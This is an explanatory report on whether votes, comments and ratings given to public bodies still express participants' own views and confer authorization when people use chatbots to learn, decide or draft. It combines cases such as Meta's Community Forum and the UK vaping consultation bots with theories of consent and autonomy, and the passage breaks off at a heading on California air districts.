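# Authenticity of human input when participants form their views with AI assistance

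## Public input and the points at which AI enters it

Public input consists of the votes, ratings, comments and recommendations that members of the public give to a decision-making body, such as a regulator, a city council, a parliament or, in recent years, a company that trains AI systems. These bodies ask for input partly to find out what people think and partly to claim the public's authorization. Some participants now read up on the issue with a chatbot, argue it through with one, or have one write their answer. The question of authenticity is whether the resulting input is still the participants' own view, and whether it can still give a decision the public's backing.

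### Three forms of public input

The simplest form of public input is the open consultation, in which a decision-maker publishes a proposal and anyone may respond. In the United States this is called notice-and-comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish its proposal, accept written comments, consider the relevant ones and explain the rule it finally adopts. In January 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, proposed to ban most noncompete clauses, the contract terms that stop workers from joining a rival firm. It received more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 of them in favor, and adopted the ban in April 2024. Despite the support, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, holding that the agency had no power to make it. Commenters are self-selected, and the law treats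 their comments as information and argument, not as votes.

The organizers of a minipublic choose participants by lot and give them time to learn about an issue and discuss it before they judge. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the trade-off between reaching many people through open consultations and getting more depth from the few in a minipublic. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, is a minipublic in which participants take the same survey at the start and end, so that organizers can measure how learning and discussion affected their opinions.

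Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a community forum in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of the 5,476 who expressed interest, the organizers invited 3,974 to deliberate and assigned 1,502 to a control group. Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 policy proposals. Over a weekend they alternated between small video discussions and plenary sessions, where competing experts answered questions that the small groups had agreed on. Then they took the survey again. In total, 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 controls answered both surveys without deliberating, which lets researchers separate the effect of the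 weekend from whatever else changed that month.

The share of Spanish participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6%, and the American share rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Chang and colleagues treat the results as generalizable to each country's population, which seems generous. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and fewer than one in ten of those interviewed ended up deliberating. Weighting by traits such as age, gender and education cannot correct for the curiosity about AI that someone needs to spend a weekend on it.

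The Meta event also belongs to the newest form, public input on how an AI model should behave. The best-known early case is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, used the online platform Polis to propose 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organizers turned the widely supported ones into a second constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and trained a model on it. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, this model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

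In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people worldwide to judge model answers and changed parts of its behavior guidelines in response. In both exercises the company decided which public input to use. The Collective Intelligence Project went on to hold repeated international consultations on AI, the Global Dialogues. Weinberg, writing in May 2026, still considered such efforts promising first steps.

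### Evidence and authorization

Public input is evidence about what people want or know. It can also authorize a decision, giving the decision standing it would otherwise lack. Input usually does both, and only artificial cases separate the two.

Suppose a town of 10,000 adults is about to hold a binding referendum on selling its only park, and the council owns an AI system that predicts every resident's vote without error. The system forecasts 5,800 votes for the sale and 4,200 against. The council now has all the evidence the referendum could have supplied, so it cancels the vote and sells the park. However, no resident has agreed to the sale. Until polling day, each of the 5,800 could have voted the other way, stayed at home or campaigned for a different question, and the council removed that power by acting on the forecast. For much the same reason, a surgeon who is certain that a patient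 would consent still has to ask. The park would have been sold either way, but the council overrode the 4,200 opponents on the basis of a prediction, whereas in a referendum their neighbors would have outvoted them. The council may have legal power to sell the park anyway, in which case its legitimacy comes from its own election and the forecast adds nothing to it.

Actual AI predictions of people's views are far from perfect, and complaints about them so far mostly concern their value as evidence. Dimock's *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026) lists synthetic AI surveys, in which a model's answers stand in for people's, among the things that made this year's US elections hard to poll. Better accuracy would address that concern, but not one raised by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies.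 In *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, the OECD notes a growing market in AI "personae" for consumer research and expects similar tools for simulating citizens. It accepts narrow uses, such as speaking for future generations in long-term planning, but holds that these tools cannot fulfil a government's duty to involve its citizens.

A participant who uses a chatbot is an intermediate case between the referendum and the forecast. A real person submits the comment or casts the vote, which does not happen in the forecast, but a machine did part of the thinking or writing behind it. How much machine involvement is compatible with a valid authorization depends on the conditions the authorization has to meet.

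### What a language model is

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how such a model is trained in two stages. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns statistical patterns. Given "Once upon a", it will probably continue with "time", though some deliberate randomness keeps it from always producing the likeliest continuation. The developers then train it further so that its answers fit values such as helpfulness and fairness, even where the likeliest continuation would not. Both stages introduce leanings. The text used in the first stage contains more of some languages and opinions than of others, and the OECD warns that such imbalances can encode political bias and give people non-neutral help when they research an issue or draft a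 contribution. In the second stage, the developers decide which answers to reward, and on a contested subject there may be no neutral choice. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is a small demonstration of this, since changing the list of principles measurably changed the model's answers. A user who sees only one reply can hardly tell which way it leans.

### Learning, weighing and wording

AI can enter at three points as a person forms and gives input. The first is when the person learns about the issue. A worker who wants to comment on noncompete clauses may ask a chatbot what they are and who gains from them, or the organizers may supply AI-made material. In Massachusetts, where legislators file more than 6,000 bills in an average year, a nonprofit platform named MAPLE gives residents AI summaries of them, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation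 in policymaking*. Participants in deliberative polls may also use AI at this stage. Between the first and second surveys of the Meta event, the share of participants who had ever used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to the deliberations, which were about chatbots, so some participants apparently first used one while forming their views on the topic.

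Participants next decide which considerations matter most and what position to take. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who had AI research their ballot and help them choose a candidate. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots recommend candidates and also get facts about voting wrong.

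The last point at which AI enters is wording. MAPLE is testing a feature that helps residents draft testimony on a bill, and any general chatbot will turn a few notes into a formal letter. In practice the points overlap. Someone who asks for "a comment opposing this rule" has settled on a conclusion, but the chatbot supplies reasons as well as wording, and some of those reasons may be new to them. The points are still worth distinguishing because a person can pick up a false claim from a chatbot and reason about it independently, or reach a view unaided and use AI only for the wording.

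Organizers also use AI on input that participants have already finished. In 2024, the English city of Cambridge used software to analyze residents' comments on neighborhood design, and its staff estimated that this halved the time the work took. Weinberg imagines a case in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise its effect on one immigrant neighborhood, and an AI summary folds them into a vague category or drops them. That summary would misreport what people said, but it would not affect whether they meant it. The distinction between reporting views and shaping them is less clear when an AI summary goes back to people who are still deliberating. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for instance, drafts statements of a group's common ground for its members to judge. These statements help form the members' views, so the system counts as AI assistance as this report uses the term.

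### How many people do this

In October 2026, 8% of US adults, or about 20 million people, were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Use was more common among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%). The breakdown in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) roughly separates learning about candidates from choosing between them. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had seen or heard elsewhere, while 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. So about 3% of all adults wanted a chatbot's help in deciding how to vote.

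The figures are a little higher for news, which is a broader category. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of US adults got news from chatbots in February. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the markets it covers, though only 1% of people called AI their main source. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a similar rise in the use of AI for political information among more than 2,000 UK adults.

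These averages probably understate use among people who give public input. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot use for news was highest among the most avid news followers (18%) and well above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). People with strong interests and views are the most likely to answer an open consultation. Members of a minipublic have a different reason to ask a chatbot, since they must learn about an unfamiliar subject in a few days.

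Trust in chatbots varies widely depending on who is asked and what the question is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in one round of the Global Dialogues, 58% of the 1,052 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Reuters Institute asked a narrower question and found that 20% of the general public and 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots.

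There is less evidence on the use of AI in writing to public bodies. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated from word patterns that a model had helped write about 18% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator by late 2024. The only evidence for Britain is a rough proxy, a survey by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that one in six people with a legal problem turned to AI (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Respondents commonly had chatbots draft complaints and emails (Artificial Lawyer, *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs*, 2026), but not all of those went to public bodies. Use again differed by age, with 26% of people aged 18 to 24 having turned to AI over a legal problem, against 10% of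 those aged 55 to 64.

### The OECD review of 50 cases

The widest survey of AI in official participation is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 review of 50 cases from 22 countries that sorts the tools into nine uses. According to a Bertelsmann Stiftung policy brief on the review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), 15 cases used AI for "sense-making", the analysis of large volumes of comments. Nine used chatbots to guide people through a process, and eight used AI for translation. No other use had more than four cases, and "information development", which includes help with drafting a contribution, had the fewest, with two. Thirty-two of the 50 cases were pilots or one-off projects, most of them local. The OECD gathered the cases by desk research and cautions that its findings do not generalize.

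The most common use of AI in the review mainly helps organizers after people have given their input, while chatbots and translation tools mostly help people take part. Tools that help people word their views are rare. But the review covers only tools that governments and civic groups chose to install, so it misses residents who open ChatGPT at home before filling in the city's form. The survey figures suggest there are already many of them. The OECD wants governments to permit drafting help and present it as a way to put participants on an equal footing, for instance by helping people who would otherwise hold back from writing. It also warns that this help may make contributions less original and narrow the variety of opinions that a consultation exists to collect.

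## What makes a participant's input an authorization

Whether a chatbot can help with a consultation response without undermining the authorization it gives depends on what an authorization is. Philosophers developed most of the theory with kings, elected representatives and surgeons in mind, so parts of it apply poorly to a citizen on a panel.

### Authors, representatives and patients

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes modeled authority on property. Just as an owner has a right to goods, an "author" has a right to actions and can license an "actor" to perform them in the author's name. If a merchant authorizes an agent to buy a ship, the merchant owes the price as if they had bought it in person. But the agent can bind the merchant only within the terms of the commission, and an agent who pretends to have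 a commission binds nobody else.

Hobbes held that a crowd cannot authorize anything as a unit, because it consists of "many authors" who each give authority individually. A public body that claims authorization from 10,000 people therefore relies on 10,000 separate acts, and any damage from AI has to be found in those acts. Hobbes also held that inanimate things cannot be authors. An overseer may act for a bridge only because the bridge's owner or governor appointed the overseer. Presumably, a language model can likewise draft a comment, as a clerk might, but the comment's authority has to come from a person.

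This scheme gives little weight to how the author came to want something. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes even held that promises made out of fear can bind. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), classed accounts like this as formalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, such accounts cover how representatives obtain their position and how constituents can remove them. They include no standard for how well representatives act in between, which is one reason Pitkin set three other views of representation beside the formalistic one.

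When the formal view is extended to public input, a ballot counts as an authorization if an eligible person cast it under the rules, however that person formed their opinion. Elections already work this way. Polling officials don't ask voters where they got their ideas, and if they had the power to ask, they could use it to turn away opponents.

Medical ethics has a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is impermissible without consent, even if it would do the patient good, unless others are in severe danger. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp define this consent as intentionally authorizing a professional to carry out a plan, with substantial understanding and substantially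 free of control by others. Someone who authorizes a plan uses their own right to give another person the right to act, and accepts some responsibility for the result. A patient who complies because doctors give the orders has only assented, submitting without giving permission, much as a child submits to a principal's spanking.

This account leaves room for AI assistance. For Faden and Beauchamp, a patient can authorize a plan regardless of where it came from. A patient can even authorize the doctor to make every decision about treatment. Authorization also doesn't require anyone to inform the patient, who may already understand the treatment, as a physician undergoing a familiar operation does.

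Faden and Beauchamp require people to understand that they are authorizing something, separately from understanding what they are authorizing. Public bodies tend to be less strict about this. A person paid to rate a chatbot's answers may think the job is market research. If the company later cites the ratings as a public mandate, the person has given it information but not authorization, even if they thought carefully and independently about each answer.

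Hospitals and courts mostly apply a different standard, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, meaning any consent that satisfies the rules. In their example, Carol, aged 19, decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the minimum age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is not effective. Conversely, when staff merely collect a signature, which some of them call "consenting the patient", the consent can satisfy the rules without the patient having authorized anything. Public bodies have the same difficulty, because they can check little more than whether an eligible person sent in a form on time.

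The medical analogy is limited because a patient can stop an operation by refusing, while a citizen has one voice among many and has to live with the result after losing. A panel's decision needs enough sound individual acts of consent to make up a majority, so it does not fail because one member in a hundred didn't follow the briefings. Public input can therefore remain valid with more defective consent than surgery can.

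### Tests of whether a view is one's own

Neither the formal view nor the medical account requires the participant's view to be authentic in any deep sense. Faden and Beauchamp discuss authenticity, which they describe as reflective acceptance, but do not make it a separate condition of consent. Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, have treated authenticity as central but disagree about how to test for it.

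The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential test in 1971. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of these should move them. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt on an unwilling addict, who can truthfully call the craving "a force other than his own" because he wants a different desire to move him. A willing addict has the same craving but endorses it. Applied to opinions, the endorsement test makes a view mine if I accept it on reflection, regardless of where I got it.

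The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two standard objections to testing autonomy by whether a person accepts their own traits on reflection. The first concerns what acceptance means. If it means only acknowledging that a trait is part of me, I can accept an addiction or a prejudice. If it means approving, the test excludes traits that I regret but am fully responsible for. The second is that the reflection may be as tainted as the trait being judged. A person raised to be obedient will probably approve of obedience. Certifying that approval would take further reflection, which would itself need certifying, and so on without end. Someone who has discussed an issue with a chatbot for an hour is in a mild version of this position, because many of the considerations they use to judge the conclusion came from the same conversation.

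John Christman's historical test is meant to answer the second objection. According to *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), Christman started from theories like Frankfurt's and added a condition about how a person acquired a belief or desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the first version, in which a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. The later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (Christman, 2005), concerns the person's attitude to the result, so that a view is not their own if learning how they came to hold it would lead them to disavow it.

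Christman's example is a revolutionary who is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. Her devotion is not autonomous if she would reject the cause once she recovered the memory. Disliking the history is not enough, because someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still be content with the person it produced. To disavow a view, a person must want to be rid of it and feel it as an outside force. The imagined reflection must also be free of anything that guarantees its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that allowed no questions. This condition stops the regress but leaves open which influences are bad enough to count.

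Christman concedes that people are poor judges of their own minds. They credit themselves for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and routinely mistake the causes of their own behavior. He replies that in politics people get to speak for themselves even when they are wrong about themselves. A person makes a position their own by stating it in public and taking responsibility for it. He adds that such commitments are provisional and open to reasons from others. Without that qualification, a participant who signed a chatbot's draft would own it at once, and the historical test would be unnecessary. Perhaps the fairest reading is that a public statement counts as the speaker's own until the speaker learns something that would make them take it back.

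All of this reflection is hypothetical, and a review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that autonomy seems to need at least some actual reflection. Relying on hypothetical reflection also poses a practical problem, because an organizer can observe what participants do but not what they would do if they knew more.

Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends partly on how a person relates to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of philosophers, including Marina Oshana, who hold that people are not autonomous if others constrain them while they form their plans, even if they willingly accepted the constraint. Paul Benson emphasizes a sense of one's own worth as someone fit to decide. A participant who defers to a chatbot because they believe people like them cannot judge policy would meet Frankfurt's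 condition but not Benson's. Critics usually object that such accounts tacitly favor one way of life. A nun who follows her order's teaching, or a union member who always votes the union's slate, may have chosen deference knowingly, and it seems high-handed to tell them their votes are not their own.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl listed "enlightened understanding" among the criteria of a democratic process. Under this criterion, each citizen should have, within the time available, adequate and equal opportunities to discover which choice would best serve their interests. The criterion applies to the process rather than to anyone's opinion, and meeting it can require giving citizens help. A resident who cannot follow a 200-page proposal may comment on it but has no adequate opportunity to judge it. If a chatbot is the only help the resident can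 afford, banning chatbots would weaken the authorization. Allowing them makes it harder to keep opportunities equal, however, because people who pay for better models get better help.

### The skeptical argument

The case against AI-assisted input can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Input authorizes a decision only if it expresses the participant's own view.
2. A view formed under controlling influence is not the participant's own.
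3. AI assistance often exerts controlling influence.
4. So AI-assisted input often fails to authorize.

The link between authorizing and having one's own view is weakest for binding votes, because the rules give a vote its force. A man who votes as his wife wants, to keep the peace at home, has still voted. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, distinguishes two things that people call autonomy. Roughly, non-alienation is having one's life fit one's own values, and sovereignty is having the final say. The town council that relied on a perfect forecast to sell its park gave most residents the outcome they wanted but took away their say. The man who votes to keep the peace has his say but doesn't use it for the outcome he wants. Authorization seems to depend mainly on sovereignty. Having an authentic view is not enough to give someone the final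 say, and people can sometimes exercise that say without one.

A comment in a consultation is different, because the agency may lawfully disregard it. The comment can add to a decision's standing only by showing that someone who will live under the rule accepts it, and it does not show this if the sender does not hold the view. So the first premise is plausible for comments. Minipublics are in between. Their members vote, but organizers present the result as what the public thinks after learning and discussion, and a vote that a member passed on from elsewhere does not fit that description.

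The second premise depends on what control is. Bloche, in *Beyond Autonomy*, reads Faden and Beauchamp as holding that influence can take away a patient's autonomy only if the person exerting it means to control the patient. If that is right, an autocomplete tool with an unintended bias doesn't control participants, however much it changes their views, but the same suggestions would be controlling if a developer had tuned them to favor one side. This is a strange result from the participant's point of view, since her experience and final opinion could be identical in both cases. The developer's intention clearly affects how much blame the developer deserves, but it is less clear why it should determine whether the opinion is her own.

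Control also comes in degrees. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) discuss a doctor who neither threatens nor overpays potential research subjects but chooses wording that gets more of them to enroll, and ask how much of this is acceptable. Faden and Beauchamp require only that a person be substantially free of control.

A view that began in manipulation can later become a person's own. A man might join a campaign against smoking because of an advertisement that lied about the risks, then discover the lie, read the medical evidence and stay in the campaign. On Christman's test his view is his own even though it originated in manipulation, so the second premise is too strong. A more defensible version is that a view is not someone's own if they hold it only because of the influence and would drop it if they learned this.

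The worry behind the third premise has some basis, because experiments have found that autocomplete suggestions can move writers' opinions without their noticing. But moving an opinion is not the same as controlling it, and much AI assistance is simpler, such as looking up where a candidate stands. A shift in opinion also doesn't show that participants would want to reverse it, since some may have been persuaded by a good argument.

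Small effects can still change the overall result. If a panel votes yes by 52 to 48 and a chatbot moved five members from no to yes, the panel would have voted no without the chatbot, even though the other 95 members voted as they would have anyway and nobody could identify the five.

With these repairs, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that AI-assisted input is not an authorization, at least outside binding votes, if the participant would take it back after learning how it arose. How often participants would do so is an empirical question.

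### Chatbots compared with friends, parties and briefing books

A natural objection to the skeptical argument is that it would disqualify nearly everyone. People get their political views from parents, friends, churches, parties and newspapers, mostly without keeping track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, from the basic autonomy that entitles a person to speak for themselves, and notes that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. According to the encyclopedia's entry on *Political Representation*, lobbyists have written parts of legislators' bills word for word, and such a bill is still law if it passes. Participants in Meta's community forum all read the same briefing materials, which they had no part in writing. If none of these influences cancels an authorization, the skeptic has to explain why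 a chatbot's influence would.

When many participants consult the same few AI models, their input loses value mostly as evidence rather than as authorization. Friends and newspapers pull people in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows how much this independence can matter. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 repeat the answer of one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, with or without AI. As for authorization, a hundred people who read the same newspaper still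 cast a hundred votes, and a briefing book deliberately gives all participants the same source.

The skeptic's argument is stronger when the influence is hidden. Readers discount a party leaflet because it carries the party's name. Human influence is often hidden too, as Christman's survey of the psychology shows, and few people could say which of their opinions they owe to relatives. But a participant can find out who wrote a briefing book and which committee vetted it, and usually cannot find out why a chatbot mentioned cost before safety. Often the developer could not explain it either. This is a particular problem for the historical test, because participants need some access to a view's history to know whether they would disavow the view in light of it.

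Another consideration is who has a stake in the outcome. A neighbor who argues for a new bus route will have to live with the route and with the other neighbors, but a chatbot won't. The chatbot's developer usually has no interest in bus routes either, which if anything makes the chatbot a safer adviser than a party or a lobbyist. But the developer does have a stake when the public is deciding what AI systems may do. According to Steingrüber and Baum, the reason to ask the public is that reasonable people disagree about which values an AI system should follow and no expert can prove one answer correct, so developers who impose their own choice may lack the standing to do so. Giving everyone affected a say is supposed to supply a political justification where a theoretical one is missing. If participants took their answers from the developer's own model, the developer would be supplying part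 of the input meant to justify its own choice.

Steingrüber and Baum are unsure that public input can serve this purpose and suggest combining it with expert judgment. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because of existing inequalities of power, but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. Their position would allow a citizen to question a chatbot at home but not to have a model vote on their behalf. This distinction is harder to apply to a minipublic, whose members gather information and make a formal decision in the same weekend.

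These differences make some uses of AI assistance worse than using a briefing book, especially when the influence is hard to inspect and the model's developer has an interest in the answer. Still, none of them makes AI assistance different from every kind of human influence.

### Six ways to say yes

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry has drawn 100 adults by lot to decide whether a public chatbot may give medical advice, and has promised to follow the majority. Each member returns a signed form with a yes or no and a paragraph of reasons. The ministry receives a yes form in the name of one member, Helen. The table shows how the accounts apply to six ways the form might have come about.

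| How the form came about | Formal view | Consent account | Endorsement test | Historical test | Relational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen read a briefing written by people | Authorizes | Authorizes if she understood it | Her own view | Her own, barring a hidden slant she would object to | Her own |
| She asked a chatbot for facts | Authorizes | Authorizes unless the facts were badly wrong | Her own | Her own, barring a hidden slant she would object to | Her own |
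| She asked a chatbot what to think and agreed on reflection | Authorizes | Authorizes | Her own | Her own if she would keep it on learning how the answer arose | Not her own if she deferred from distrust of her own judgment |
| She took up autocompleted reasons without noticing | Authorizes | Authorizes, unless someone was steering her | Her own if she accepts them on rereading | Not her own if she would disavow them on finding out | Doubtful, as she could not contest the influence |
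| She chose yes and sent in generated reasons unread | Authorizes | The yes authorizes; the reasons do not | The yes is hers; the reasons are not | As for endorsement | As for endorsement |
| Someone filed it without her consent | Void | No authorization | No authorization, even if she agrees with it | No authorization | No authorization |

The forged form is the easiest case. Hobbes would say that it commits only the forger. Even if Helen happens to agree with every word, so that the view on the form is authentically hers, she has authorized nothing. The ministry might count the form because it doesn't know about the forgery, but that would be a mistake. If Helen heard of the form and adopted it as her own, that later act would authorize it.

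No account distinguishes the briefing from the chatbot's facts by who or what wrote them, and accuracy matters more. Suppose Helen's source wrongly tells her that doctors will review the chatbot's advice before patients see it, and she believes it. She then does not understand what she is authorizing, so her yes is defective on the consent account, whether the error came from a chatbot or a civil servant. The endorsement test misses the problem, since she sincerely accepts her view. Dahl's criterion would shift the focus to the ministry, which owed all 100 members an adequate and equal chance to get this right.

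When Helen asks the chatbot what to think, Faden and Beauchamp's account allows the proposal to come from the chatbot, and her agreement on reflection satisfies Frankfurt's test. The historical test depends on how she would react to certain facts. She might learn that the chatbot's maker hopes to sell the ministry the medical system, or that the chatbot would have recommended no if she had worded her question differently. Her yes is her own if these facts would not bother her because the reasons still convince her, but it may not be if she trusted the recommendation because she thought it neutral.

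The accounts disagree most about autocomplete. Suppose Helen starts out undecided and types "The chatbot could help people who", and she accepts the software's suggestion, "cannot afford a doctor". After a few more suggestions, she has a persuasive paragraph and has talked herself into a yes. She rereads it and finds nothing to object to, so her yes passes the endorsement test. The formal view counts it as an authorization regardless. On Christman's test, the answer depends on how she would react to learning that the software had offered reasons for only one side. She might say that they were good reasons, or she might feel that the software had made up her mind for her.

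Helen's yes counts if she chose it herself, even though she did not read the paragraph the chatbot wrote to support it. In Hobbes's terms, she gave the chatbot a narrow commission to find words for a conclusion she had already reached. But the ministry learns nothing about her from the reasons in that paragraph, and she could not defend them if another member asked. It would be different if she had let the chatbot choose between yes and no. A patient may leave every decision to a doctor because the decisions concern the patient's own body. The ministry chose Helen by lot to do the judging herself, so she could not delegate it to a chatbot or a neighbor. If the panel's rules require members to judge for themselves, even the formal view would reject a form on which the chatbot had made the choice.

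The historical test seems the most useful for a panel like this because it can rule out the influence of the one-sided autocomplete without ruling out ordinary learning and persuasion. Its weakness is that it rests on a hypothetical reaction, but the ministry could partly remedy this. Before the forms became final, it could show Helen which sentences the software suggested, tell her who made the software and which way its suggestions leaned, and let her change her answer. If she kept the yes, she would have done some of the actual reflecting that Christman's reviewer asked for. This would not help, however, if the suggestions had also changed the standards she now uses to check her answer.

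## Whether a named person stands behind an AI-written comment

The health ministry could not tell that someone had forged Helen's form. Public bodies that run open consultations face the same problem with thousands of names at once. At a minimum, the person named on a comment must exist, know about it and have agreed to send it before anyone asks how they came to hold the view.

A comment can meet this condition even if its sender did not write it or think hard about it, and even if it misstates what the sender thinks. The condition is also vague about how much the sender has to know. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that lets a resident register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review. In Hobbes's terms, the resident has given the service a broad commission, and each objection seems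 to be the resident's own as long as it stays within that commission. However, a planning officer would naturally assume that the objector had looked at the project, so the objection is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Four things people call fake

Complaints about fake or AI-generated comments lump together four things. An automated response comes from a program that fills in the form, perhaps thousands of times, with no person behind it. A forged comment carries the name of a real person who never agreed to it. A campaign letter starts from an organization's template; real people agree to send it, and AI may vary the wording so that no two copies look alike. A chatbot draft is a single comment that one person writes with a chatbot and submits. Only campaign letters and chatbot drafts meet the minimum condition that a named person stands behind the comment, though they may have other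 faults.

Comments can be faked or mass-produced without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, received 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. About 18 million of them were fake, including millions from a single college student, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a *Fast Company* article. New York's attorney general later fined several "lead generators", companies that had together impersonated millions of real people. Mass campaigns also predate chatbots. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Language models mainly make it easier to vary such comments, which makes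 it harder for officials to recognize them as copies.

### The UK vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK's health department opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and discarded 90,835 (76%) as the work of bots. The discarded responses did not follow the path a person would take when filling in the form by hand. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

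Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, based partly on data they obtained under freedom of information law. Almost all the bot responses concerned a single proposal, to restrict sales of disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Of the 27,921 responses the department kept, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If it had also counted the bot responses, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose them.

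Nothing in the evidence shows that anyone used a language model, although *The Guardian* described the senders as AI bots. Every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, according to Bot Mutiny, and all but two of them answered just three questions. A short script can submit answers like these 90,000 times. A language model would have been useful for the form's 27 free-text boxes, but the bots left them all empty.

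Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification, because it has not disclosed its detection methods and has refused to release the technical data. The published figures do not rule out that a campaign website collected clicks from real supporters and passed them on by script. Those responses would also have come from a few addresses and departed from the normal path, even though real people had agreed to send them. There is no sign that this happened, and an organizer with 90,000 genuine supporters would have had good reason to protest when the government discarded their answers. But traffic patterns directly show only how responses arrived, so the department had to infer that nobody had agreed to send them.

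The department could also detect only crude fakes. If a program had written varied comments and sent them from many addresses, they might have ended up among the 27,921. Ireland's health department could check even less when it held its own vaping consultation that winter. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), it collected no identifying information, so it could not class any of its 15,821 responses as fraudulent, and it accepted the word of anyone who ticked a box saying they lived in Ireland.

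### Letters to two California air districts

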